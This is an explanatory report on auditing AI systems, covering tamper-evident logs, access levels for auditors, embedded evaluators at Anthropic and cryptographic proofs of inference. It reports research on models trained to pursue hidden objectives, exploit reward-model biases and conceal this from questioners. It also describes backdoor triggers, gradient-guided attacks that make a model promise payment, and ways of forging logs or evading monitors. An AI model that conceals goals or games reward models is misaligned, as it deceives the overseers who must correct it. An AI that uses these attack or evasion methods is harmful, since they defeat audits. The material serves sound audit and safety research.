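An auditor who recalculates the chain gets 33 for the second entry, but the trail still has 31. If the forger replaces the 31 as well, the third entry no longer matches. The forger has to recalculate every later hash to make the trail consistent again, which changes the last hash from 25 to 39. If the insurer had sent the latest hash every evening to the bank that sells its policies, the bank would notice the change. Without an outside copy, whoever controls the whole file can rewrite it, or delete the last few entries and leave a shorter chain that still passes the check.

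Forging an entry that fits the toy chain is easy, but Ojewale and colleagues' software uses SHA-256, a standard hash function, and nobody knows a practical way to forge an entry that fits a chain built with it. They also suggest a way to link trails between companies. The model's developer could publish a signed reference to an entry in its own trail, with the model version and a hash of the file, and the insurer could link to that reference without seeing the developer's private records.

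The chain protects entries only after someone has written them, so an engineer can still record a false reason or leave out an incident. Ojewale and colleagues add that a trail shows the order of events but not their causes. They have shown that the software is easy to attach to common tools, but they leave it to future studies to test whether auditors reach better conclusions with it.

### Systems that act

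Suppose the insurer now lets the assistant pay small claims by itself. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, argue that a system that can act needs more detailed records than the trail above, which follows the life of a model and not each payment, retry or handover. For any action, an auditor should be able to establish five things:

1. What the system did, including the amount and the account it paid.
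2. The context, including any earlier attempts that a safety check had blocked.
3. Whether the action complied with a stated policy.
4. Who or what was responsible, from the customer's request through the model to the payment tool.
5. Whether anyone could have altered the record.

The third depends on which fields the designers chose. If a rule requires a person to approve every payment above 1,000 pounds, but the records have no field for approval, an auditor cannot tell whether the insurer followed the rule, however many other events it logged. Nian and colleagues prove this formally and call the result shallow, but it is a useful warning against judging logs by their volume.

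For the fifth heading, they distinguish four levels of protection: none, an append-only log, a hash chain, and digital signatures that outsiders can check. They also propose an Auditability Card, on which a supplier would describe its system under all five headings and explain what happens when logs are missing.

Keeping such records need not slow a system down much. The researchers tested Aegis, their own program that checks each tool call before it runs and then signs a record of it. Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, while a model typically takes one to thirty seconds to reply. It stopped all 48 attacks they had selected and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. But it recorded only part of the chain of responsibility, and the researchers have not yet carried out a complete audit of a deployed system. They also used only rules that a machine can check, such as "get approval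 above 1,000 pounds", which excludes rules like "do not mislead the customer".

Reconstructing events without logs works much less well. The same group hid statistical signals in the text of several cooperating agents so that an auditor could later tell which agent wrote what. When all agent identifiers were removed, the method achieved only 22 to 24% attribution, compared with at most about 4% for the alternatives.

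### The EU's logging duties

The European Union's AI Act requires some record-keeping for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used for hiring or credit scoring. Ojewale and colleagues point to Article 12, which requires these systems to log events automatically so that regulators can verify whether they operated as intended. Articles 19 and 26 require both the system's supplier and the organisation using it to keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Under Article 72, the supplier must also have a written plan for post-market monitoring and follow it, collecting and analysing data on the system's performance throughout its life.

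The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

The Act does not require hash chains, so a supplier could comply with Article 12 and still edit its logs. The claims assistant would probably fall outside these duties, because the Act's list covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance but not household claims.

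### What practitioners told NIST

The NIST report gives an idea of how far ordinary practice is from these proposals. In April and May 2025 the agency's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three online workshops, with 33 federal specialists, 26 invited outsiders and 157 people from a wider consortium. The roughly 200 outside experts included model developers, companies that use models, independent evaluators and academics. Rao and colleagues also reviewed 87 papers. They sorted the material into six kinds of monitoring, each with its own gaps and barriers.

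| Monitoring | Question | Main problems |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Drift is hard to detect; sets of correct answers, baselines and tools for comparing models are lacking; long-term tracking takes effort |
| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Logs are scattered across many machines; indirect costs go untracked |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to people and of high quality? | Companies know little about who uses a system, why, and how it changes them; feedback is hard to collect |
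| Security | Is it safe from attack and misuse? | Deceptive behaviour is hard to detect |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and rules? | Few organisations track breaches of their terms of service; the rules are complex and keep changing |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Measures of benefit are lacking; incident reports miss harm spread thinly over many people; open-weight models are hard to follow after release |

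Other problems affect all six. Methods and tools lack trusted standards, and what to measure depends on how the model is used. Developers often don't know how customers use a model, and customers cannot see inside it. Human reviewers struggle to keep up as systems grow and suppliers release new versions. Monitoring takes money and expert time, while competition rewards speed, and companies have little incentive to report their own incidents. One participant said the plan for responding to a detected anomaly was unclear.

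Monitoring becomes an audit only if an examiner compares the results with a limit set beforehand. For example, an insurer's dashboard can show that failures rose from 2% to 4%, but an examiner still has to check whether 4% exceeds the limit.

A study like this can show that people in very different jobs run into the same obstacles, but not how common those obstacles are or whether monitoring prevents harm. The organisers asked about gaps, barriers and concerns, so they were likely to hear about many. They took notes instead of recording the sessions, so the quotations are only nearly word for word. Human factors came up more among participants than in the papers. Rao and colleagues take this as a possible sign that researchers have neglected the subject, but it could also reflect who attended. Staff drafted the six categories with help from three language models, and participants in the largest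 workshop then commented on the draft, so their broad agreement is weak evidence that six is the right number. The review covered papers only up to June 2025, and some of the tools have improved since.

### Logs and privacy

A customer reporting a burglary might tell an insurer's assistant that her former husband still has a key, or that the thief took her medication. An auditor needs her words to judge the reply, but once the insurer stores them, they can leak or reach people she never meant to tell. Rao and colleagues list this conflict among the barriers to monitoring. They cite a warning, from work on AI agents, that times and details of activity can identify someone even without a name, and a report that companies often cannot legally share logs containing personal data without consent.

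OpenTelemetry leaves messages out by default, partly for this reason. For live systems with sensitive content, it recommends storing the text separately, with stricter access, and putting only a reference in the trace. This keeps the evidence complete and lets fewer people read it, but the insurer still holds everything its customers confided. The insurer also has to decide who may read the text and for how long, which the conventions don't specify.

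Redaction removes names, addresses and similar details before storage. It works best on information with a predictable form, such as a phone number. Rao and colleagues mention a study of chatbot logs in which automatic detectors mostly missed what was sensitive in sexually explicit conversations. Redaction can also remove details the auditor needs, such as the date of the burglary, without which nobody can check whether the policy was in force.

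Ojewale and colleagues' software can store a hash of each message instead of the text. If the customer has kept an exact copy of the conversation, the insurer can confirm that it is genuine. But nobody can score a hash or search it for bad advice, and an outsider can uncover a short message by hashing likely guesses until one matches. Hashes are more useful when the text is kept in a separate store. Deleting an entry from the middle of a hash chain breaks the chain, which is a problem when a customer has a right to have her data erased. If the chain holds only the hash of her message, the insurer can delete the text and leave the chain intact.

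Aggregated analysis goes further and reports only on groups of conversations. Anthropic's tool Clio does this for conversations with its Claude models, and Rao and colleagues quote its makers on a "privacy vs. granularity trade-off". The insurer could learn this way that questions about floods had doubled and that many customers asked the same thing twice, without an employee reading a conversation. But it would not see individual cases. If the reports leave out groups of fewer than 50 people to protect privacy, they will not include the five customers who were told to switch the power back on.

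Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established which of these protections leave records good enough for an audit. Deleting logs early also limits what can be checked later. An insurer that erases conversations after 30 days has less data to leak, but if it refuses a customer's claim three months after a conversation, it can't check what the assistant told them.

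## How much access auditors need

Logs cover only the conversations customers have had. To learn what a model would do in other situations, an auditor has to test it or study how it works, and researchers disagree about how much access that takes. Cen and Alur argue that black-box access is the minimum for a meaningful audit and that full access is often unnecessary. Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit. But Casper and colleagues also find black-box access useful, and Cen and Alur accept that some audits need more, so they disagree mainly about what access an auditor should get by default.

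### The case for black-box access

Cen and Alur consider what an auditor could learn from the training data, the training procedure, the model's design without its weights, and the finished model. Only the finished model gives direct evidence about the system that customers will use, because the other three do not determine its behaviour. They compare black-box access to crash-testing a car, whereas an auditor who also has the weights can inspect every part.

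Black-box tests are easy to reuse. A regulator could put the same 2,000 questions to the claims assistants of ten insurers, whatever models they run on, and repeat them after each update. At 1.3 pence a conversation, one round of 20,000 conversations would cost about 260 pounds, though marking the answers would cost much more. The questions can cover situations that haven't arisen yet, such as a flood in a town that has never had one. Developers are also more likely to agree to these tests because they don't have to share their code, data or weights.

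Cen and Alur concede that black-box audits have several blind spots besides the developer's intentions and working practices. A black-box test can show that 2% of answers are wrong without showing why one customer got a wrong answer or how to prevent the next one. A company may find ways to pass the test without meeting the test's purpose. Some audits, such as checking whether a developer has removed the influence of deleted data from a model, may need more than queries.

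Facebook's News Feed shows why an auditor might also want to see the formulas inside a system. Around 2017, the formula that ranked posts gave emoji reactions five times as much weight as likes. It took until 2019 for the company's own data scientists to find that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. Someone testing the feed from outside might have noticed many angry posts. An auditor who could read the formula would have seen the reason at once and could have asked the company to justify it.

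To work out how much further access an audit needs, Cen and Alur treat it as a hypothesis test. Let $g(f)$ measure how far a system $f$ exceeds some limit, so that the system complies if $g(f) \le 0$. If the claims assistant may get at most 1% of answers wrong and its true error rate is $p$, then

$$g(f) = p - 0.01.$$

The auditor starts by presuming either compliance or a breach, and drops that presumption only if the results would be improbable if it were true. Suppose the auditor asks 2,000 questions and accepts a 5% risk of wrongly dropping the presumption. An assistant exactly at the limit would give 20 wrong answers on average. An auditor who presumes compliance can report a breach only if there are 29 or more wrong answers, while one who presumes a breach can certify the assistant only if there are 12 or fewer. An assistant that gives 20 wrong answers therefore passes or fails depending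 only on which presumption the auditor started with.

The presumption also affects how much evidence a company will offer. If the law presumes compliance, the company gains nothing by handing over more, because weak evidence leaves the presumption in place. If it presumes a breach, the company has a reason to volunteer logs, test results and perhaps deeper access. Cen and Alur point out that New York's hiring law requires "statistically significant" audits without specifying which presumption applies. Since a significance test can reject a presumption but not confirm it, an employer with a fair tool might never produce a significant result.

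### Why queries may not be enough

A language model accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so a black-box auditor has to guess which ones matter. Casper and colleagues argue that such guessing is an unreliable way to find rare faults. A backdoor is an extreme case, in which someone trains the model to behave normally unless a message contains a particular trigger. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger will probably never type it.

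Queries also test the whole system at once. If the claims assistant doesn't reveal another customer's address when asked, the auditor can't tell whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked the reply. The difference matters if the filter later breaks. And a developer who knows the test questions can train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying fault.

An auditor with the weights can search more systematically than one who can only query the model. Suppose the auditor wants to know whether any message could make the assistant promise payment. Using queries alone, the auditor tries different messages and keeps the ones that come closest. If the auditor has the weights, a program can use the gradient to estimate how changing each token in the message would affect the probability of the words "we will pay". The program swaps in the most promising tokens, checks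 the result and repeats. The successful message often looks like gibberish, so a human tester would be unlikely to think of it.

However, attackers have used open-weight models to build such messages that also worked on closed models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. A black-box auditor can do the same, but if a message fails to transfer, a better one may still exist. Casper and colleagues also accept that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive with white-box ones. Their stronger argument is that the two find different kinds of failure, so an auditor limited to queries will miss some.

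Fine-tuning also lets auditors test whether a model can still do the dangerous things it was trained to refuse. Refusal training can leave the underlying ability intact, and training the model on a few harmful examples can reveal it. This test matters most if criminals could steal or download the weights, or fine-tune the model through the developer's own service.

The case for studying a model's internals is more mixed. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model flatters users by matching their politics. Queries can show only that it did not do so in the cases tried. If a program trained to read the model's activations could not predict whether the user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, that would be better evidence that the model isn't adjusting its answers. But a user's stated politics will probably leave some trace in the activations,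 and finding one would not show whether the model uses it.

The table shows which techniques each level of access makes possible, following Casper and colleagues' classification.

| Technique | Black-box | Grey-box, with token probabilities | White-box | Outside-the-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set questions and hand-written attacks | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Attacks guided by token probabilities | No | Yes | Yes | No |
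| Attacks guided by gradients | No | No | Yes | No |
| Study of activations | No | No | Yes | No |
| Fine-tuning to bring out hidden abilities | No | No | Yes | No |
| Checks of training data, code and methods | No | No | No | Yes |

De facto white-box access permits everything in the white-box column while protecting the weights. Auditors can also protect the weights by writing tests on a mock model and mock data, then having the developer run those tests on the real ones. Or they can work at the developer's premises, as more than 300 International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear sites. Secure computation may eventually allow some checks without showing the auditor any secrets.

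Casper and colleagues make a good case for more than black-box access when a fault is rare, someone has hidden it, or an attacker will look for it, but their case is weaker when the audit criterion is a rate. Cen and Alur doubt that New York's bias audits need more than black-box access and a suitable set of applicants, because the law covers whom a tool selects. Black-box access should also be enough to measure the claims assistant's error rate, provided the test questions resemble what customers ask.

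### A search for a hidden objective

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested the value of access in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They deliberately gave a model a fault and asked teams who didn't know about it to find it.

The fault involved reward models, programs that score a language model's answers during training. Reward models have biases, which a language model can learn to exploit instead of giving good answers. The researchers trained their model on invented documents describing such biases, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these biases and to avoid admitting this when asked. The model also exploited biases that appeared only in the documents, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models and not just a list of habits.

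Of the four teams, the three that had the weights and the training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. The successful teams used several techniques, including attacks, study of the activations and searches of the training data. The data helped a great deal because it contained the invented documents, which described what the model was doing.

This supports Casper and colleagues, but less strongly than the score suggests. If one team was going to fail regardless of its access, there was a one in four chance that it would be the restricted team. The restricted team also lacked both the weights and the data, so the result does not show which of them it needed. An objective that arises by accident during training may not be described in any document, so an auditor could have all the training data and still not know what to search for.

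*AuditBench*, published by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues in 2026, is a larger test. It contains 56 models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour, such as excessive deference to the user or secret loyalty to a country, all trained not to confess. The auditor was an AI agent with different sets of tools. White-box tools sometimes helped, but the agent did best with black-box tools, especially ones that used another model to generate varied prompts. Some tools that worked well alone did not help the agent, perhaps partly because it used them badly. Models that had learned their behaviour from invented documents were easier to audit than those that had learned it from examples of the behaviour. The model behind the 2025 result had also learned from invented documents, which is another reason for caution about that result.

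### AI Assurance Levels

Readers of an audit report need to know how much access the auditor had. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier developers. At higher levels, the auditor relies less on the company's word and can detect more determined attempts to hide something. The table gives their estimates from January 2026.

| Level | Typical length and access | Cost | What it can miss | Feasible |
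|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access to several versions, some internal information | $300,000 to $600,000 | Any deliberate concealment; gaps between documents and practice | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, decision records, staff interviews | $1 million or more | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
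| AAL-3, high | Years; white-box access, training data, any process or relevant employee | Several million dollars a year | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027 |

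After three weeks of testing, an AAL-1 auditor might report finding no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-2 auditor might report having repeated some of the company's tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure. Neither auditor could rule out a second, secret model. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

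They judge that AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, for technical and organisational reasons. At AAL-3, an auditor has to account for the company's computing power well enough to notice a large undisclosed training run, which they describe as technically difficult. The auditor also needs tamper-resistant records of training, automatic detection of changes in behaviour, and thorough research into the internals of the company's models. AAL-4 adds physical tests of chips for tampering. One system for secure evaluation has been trialled with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, but only on small models not in production use. AAL-3 also makes heavy organisational demands, because someone other than the audited company must pay for the audit, several accredited firms must stay involved for years, and an oversight body must be able to inspect their work. The 2027 dates assumed that large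 investments would begin soon.

### Evaluators inside the company

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that frontier developers let outside evaluators work alongside their employees, with ongoing access similar to an employee's. He wanted companies to slow the improvement of their models, and outsiders would need a way to check that they had. The evaluators would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Amodei committed Anthropic to doing this whether or not its competitors followed.

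Amodei also acknowledged why Anthropic's own publications weren't enough. Its reports run to hundreds of pages, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, called the proposal extremely naive, Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* Chiodo thinks auditors mainly need access to people, because someone who receives a million documents will get no more done than someone who receives none. But he also worries that auditors who get a desk and a badge and go for Friday drinks with the staff will make friends and find it harder to criticize. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural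 capture".

Chiodo's two concerns conflict, since auditors can't interview staff at length without getting to know them. Rotating the auditors would help, as would the cooling-off periods that Brundage and colleagues recommend before anyone moves between an auditor and a developer. Amodei cites the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks as a precedent. But bank supervisors answer to a public authority and don't depend on the bank's goodwill for their access, whereas Anthropic's evaluators are there because the company invited them.

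The other main objection concerns redaction. Under Amodei's terms, evaluators may publish their findings, but Anthropic may redact material that is proprietary, legally privileged or sensitive for security. It may not redact findings merely because they are unfavourable. Chiodo said that a company that reserves a right to redact at the outset has "already lost the game in terms of safety", and Edwards expects redaction to become a political and commercial matter.

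In October, Anthropic went ahead and gave employee-like access to METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) puts the team at six. In the same article, Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face cautions that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety evidence could help malicious users or competitors, so the company prefers to show it to evaluators who can publish their conclusions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, Amodei included embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation.

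### What METR found at Anthropic

METR had by then been reading unredacted Anthropic documents for about a year. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts with and without redactions. METR acknowledged that its methods at the time would not have held up if a developer had tried to game the review.

Even so, this kind of access has uncovered errors. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. The argument relied partly on an internal survey about how staff used the models, and Anthropic's summary of the survey had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone.

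A later case involved public and private versions of the same report. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called a speed-up of more than two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. Someone with only the public report could not have known how close the estimate was to two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

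Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's largest study, which lasted from 12 August to 29 October. METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to hold around fifteen interviews and examine data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though it used Anthropic's models free of charge.

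METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised METR. An index of benchmark scores gave 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR's possible explanations were that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

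METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could accelerate other developers. METR was free to share its main conclusions and to disclose that redactions had affected the supporting evidence. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

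A British House of Commons committee then asked about the redactions. On 4 December, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied that the company could not give the committee the full report or the missing information. She accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify and called it a trade-off.

Withholding the evidence matters because METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations. A second expert might read it differently, but at present outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. Companies could allow more scrutiny without publishing everything. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving unredacted reports to boards and, in some cases, regulators, while the Illinois law lets a company show its auditor sensitive material on site. Anthropic could use a similar arrangement to let a second evaluator check METR's conclusions.

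More access would not solve every problem, however. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that talk of auditing is premature because companies do not make standardised safety claims that someone could verify, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. This objection applies less to METR's study because it measured a rate of progress. If a company asked an evaluator to certify that a model is safe, the evaluator would first have to decide what "safe" means, and even with full access would have no agreed standard to check the answer against.

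### Auditing a rented model

The insurer cannot give an auditor the weights or training records of a model it rents, but its own prompts, software and logs are enough for many faults. Suppose black-box tests show that the assistant gets half of its flood questions wrong, and the traces show that the search software keeps retrieving the clause on burst pipes. The insurer can fix that itself. If the software had retrieved the right clause and the model had misread it, the auditor could show that the model was at fault but could not find out why. The insurer could still send flood questions to a person until the developer supplied a better model.

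If the insurer switched to an open-weight model, its auditor could study the activations and fine-tune the model, though the training data might remain secret. The insurer would also have to run the model or pay someone to do so, and take on safety work that the developer now does, which is a lot for a company that only wants to answer customers' questions.

A shared audit is more practical, because a developer with thousands of business customers won't admit an auditor from each but can commission one audit and give them all the report. The report should state which version the auditor examined, what access they had and which techniques they used, because Casper and colleagues argue that readers need to know the access and methods to interpret an audit properly. The insurer's contract could also require the developer to run a limited number of tests on the insurer's behalf, such as checking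 whether a gradient-guided attack can make the model promise payment under the insurer's system prompt, which a general audit would not cover.

The insurer then has to know that it is renting the version the auditor examined, but the version name in its traces comes from the developer. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors develop statistical signatures to match audited models with deployed ones. For example, the developer's auditor could publish how often the model gives certain answers to a fixed set of prompts, and the insurer could send the same prompts at the same temperature. If the audited version answered "yes" to one of them 70% of the time and the rented version did so in 480 of 1,000 attempts, chance would not explain the difference. A close match would be weaker evidence that the versions are the same, since two versions can agree on the chosen prompts and differ elsewhere.

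### How to settle the dispute

Researchers could settle much of the disagreement by running the same audit at several levels of access on models with known faults. They would randomly assign auditors black-box or white-box access, each with or without the training data. This would separate the value of the weights from the value of the data, which the 2025 experiment could not do. Every group would need the same time and budget, because an auditor without the weights could spend the money saved on more queries.

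Some of the models should have no planted fault, so that the researchers can count false alarms. The others should have different kinds of faults, planted in different ways, including some that leave no description of the fault in the training data. At least one should be an ordinary fault, such as misreading policy exclusions, because most companies that use language models worry more about wrong answers than about hidden objectives.

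The experiment would have to be much larger than one with four teams. Suppose each kind of access were tested on 40 models, and auditors found the fault in half of the models with one kind and three-quarters with the other. The gap would be about 2.4 standard errors, which is reasonably convincing. Eighty audits by people would be expensive. AI agents could do them more cheaply, but *AuditBench* suggests that an agent may fail to exploit a tool that is useful to others, so the researchers should have people repeat some of the audits.

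Planted faults may still differ from those that arise in ordinary training. Investigators could therefore also use real failures whose cause a developer has already found, and give the model as it was before the discovery to auditors who haven't been told about the fault. If auditors with only black-box access found most of those faults, Cen and Alur's default would look sensible even for serious risks. If they regularly missed faults that others found in the weights or the training data, regulators would have a good reason to require access to those.

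## The case for cryptographic and hardware proof

Reviews and logs depend on statements by the company being audited. The version name in the insurer's traces comes from the developer, and an auditor who reads a list of training data has to trust whoever compiled it. Supporters of cryptographic proof argue that a company can prove some of these statements without revealing its weights or its data.

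Providers have a financial reason to misreport which model they ran. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways to save money at the customer's expense, including sending requests to a smaller model at busy times, storing the weights with less precision, cutting off the start of a long conversation and reusing an old answer to a similar question. A customer who sees only the text cannot detect these shortcuts if the provider takes them rarely enough. If a cheaper model handled one conversation in a hundred, 500 of the insurer's customers a month would get answers from a model the insurer had never tested. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) adds that an attacker could tamper with the reply on its way to the user.

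### Commitments to weights and datasets

A cryptographic commitment is a short published value that fixes a file's contents without revealing them. To make one, the developer combines the file $m$ with a long random number $r$ and publishes the hash of both:

$$c = H(m, r).$$

Nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same hash, and the random number stops outsiders from testing guesses about the contents. The developer can later show the file and the number to an auditor, who recalculates the hash.

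For a large dataset, a structure called a Merkle tree lets the developer reveal one document at a time. Software hashes each document, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one value, the root, remains. With four documents, the root is

$$H\big(H(h_1, h_2),\, H(h_3, h_4)\big).$$

To show that the third document is in the set, the developer supplies the document and the hashes $h_4$ and $H(h_1, h_2)$, and the auditor recalculates the root. With a million documents, the auditor needs only 20 extra hashes.

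The developer can also prove that a document is absent. If the documents are sorted by hash, and an auditor has checked the order, the developer can do this by revealing the two neighbouring entries between which the missing hash would fall. The insurer could use this to check that a customer's conversation is not in the committed training data. But the check covers only the exact text, so it would miss a copy with one comma deleted.

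A commitment shows that a file has not changed since the developer published the commitment, but not that the file contains the model answering customers or that the developer trained only on the committed dataset.

### Proving which model wrote a reply

A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone did a computation correctly without revealing its secret inputs. Here the weights are secret, and the checker knows the commitment, the prompt and the reply.

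Checking a computation can take far less work than repeating it. Most of a language model's arithmetic is matrix multiplication. Suppose a provider claims that $WX = Y$, where

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix},\quad X=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\4&1\end{pmatrix},\quad Y=\begin{pmatrix}6&5\\14&5\end{pmatrix}.$$

The 14 in $Y$ should be 13. To test the claim, the checker picks two random numbers, say $r = (5, 7)$, and compares $W(Xr)$ with $Yr$. The results are $(65, 100)$ and $(65, 105)$, which differ, so the claim is false. The check misses this error only when the first random number is zero, which has a one in two billion chance if the checker picks each number from two billion possibilities. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the check needs about 1,400 times fewer multiplications than the full product.

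In this example the checker sees the weights. Practical systems avoid that, in outline, as follows:

1. The provider commits to the weights and to the intermediate numbers in the computation.
2. A hash of those commitments supplies the random numbers, so the provider cannot choose convenient ones or change the computation after seeing them.
3. The provider answers algebraic checks that cover all the multiplications. For other steps, such as turning scores into probabilities, it shows that each value appears in a fixed table.
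4. The provider masks everything it reveals with further random numbers, so that the checker learns nothing about the weights.

The checker has to trust the hash function and the checking software, but not the provider.

These proofs used to be practical only for small models. zkLLM, a 2024 system, took 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion weights, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). In November 2026, Anthropic and collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare released FlashProve, which works on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model that has 400 billion weights and uses about 17 billion of them for each token. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that one H100 graphics processor (GPU) proves about 110 tokens a second and a customer's computer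 can check a proof in about 17 seconds. Proving takes about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary serving, or 94 times at the heaviest load tested.

A FlashProve proof covers less than a whole conversation. Solberg (2026), whose paper *Sable* describes a rival system, explains that FlashProve by default checks a single token, the most likely one after the preceding text. FlashProve can check every token against a looser standard, but it does not check sampling, and it handles only 1,024 tokens at a time. The claims assistant samples its replies and uses about 5,700 tokens in a conversation, so the insurer could not yet rely on FlashProve.

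Sable proves every token of a reply, including the sampling and where the reply ends, for texts of up to 16,384 tokens. Solberg tested it on models with up to about 32 billion weights. Proving took 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens and cost 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. At that price, proofs for all of the insurer's conversations would cost about 4,500 dollars a month. However, Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights. The insurer would reach that number in twelve days, so for now Sable suits open-weight models.

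Both systems generate proofs for a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because ordinary GPU arithmetic can vary slightly between runs. FlashProve's version disagreed with the 16-bit model about the most likely next token at 7 to 9% of positions in test texts, and Sable's version of one model disagreed at about 14%. A provider could serve the whole-number version to customers, which would make the proof exact. The loss of quality may be small, since two of Sable's models scored within two percentage points of the originals on standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic. But if the provider serves the original, the proof covers only the whole-number copy, and Song notes that an honest provider will sometimes be unable to produce a proof because the copy would have answered differently.

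Song proposes proving random pieces of the normal computation instead, within a tolerance for rounding. At the default settings, a provider could skip almost half of the computation on every reply and still pass. Reducing that to a tenth would make proving take 6.6 times as much work. One such proof for a model with only 0.6 billion weights took seven and a half minutes.

The software can also contain mistakes. Anthropic's team verified the protocol behind FlashProve in the proof assistant Lean, but Pogorelec reports that the team does not guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match.

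### Trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that can attest which program it ran. When the provider starts its serving program there, the processor hashes the program and signs the hash with a secret key from the manufacturer. The insurer checks the signature and compares the hash with that of a program an auditor has approved. If the approved program loads only weights that match the published commitment, the signature is also evidence that the provider loaded the committed model.

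Hardware proof adds much less overhead than a cryptographic proof. In *IMMACULATE*, Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026) cite an overhead of about 20% on H100 GPUs. They also ran a model with 70 billion weights in a protected area of an Intel processor, but without a GPU it took about 400 times as long as normal serving.

But the insurer has to trust more people. According to Song, it must trust the chip maker's keys and built-in software, as well as the chip's resistance to side channels, which are leaks through signs such as timing or power use. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, add that the method requires assumptions about whoever operates the hardware. This is awkward because the operator is often the company being audited and has physical possession of the machines. Some providers would also need new equipment, since Google's and Amazon's own AI chips do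 not offer this protection.

| Tool | What an outsider must trust | Size of model demonstrated | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | The hash function | 400 billion weights | 39 minutes for FlashProve, which then covers about 16 million requests |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The hash function and the checking software | 400 billion weights, about 17 billion in use per token | About 72 to 94 times normal GPU time |
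| Trusted execution environment | The chip maker, the chip's security and, in part, its operator | At least 70 billion weights | About 20% extra on an H100 |

### Secret tests of secret models

An auditor may want to hide test questions so that the developer cannot train the model on them, while the developer wants to hide the weights. A trusted execution environment can protect both. Each side encrypts its material and releases its key only after checking which program is running in the environment. The program then runs the test and outputs the scores that both sides agreed to share. They could even agree on a white-box test, such as a gradient-guided search, without giving the auditor the weights.

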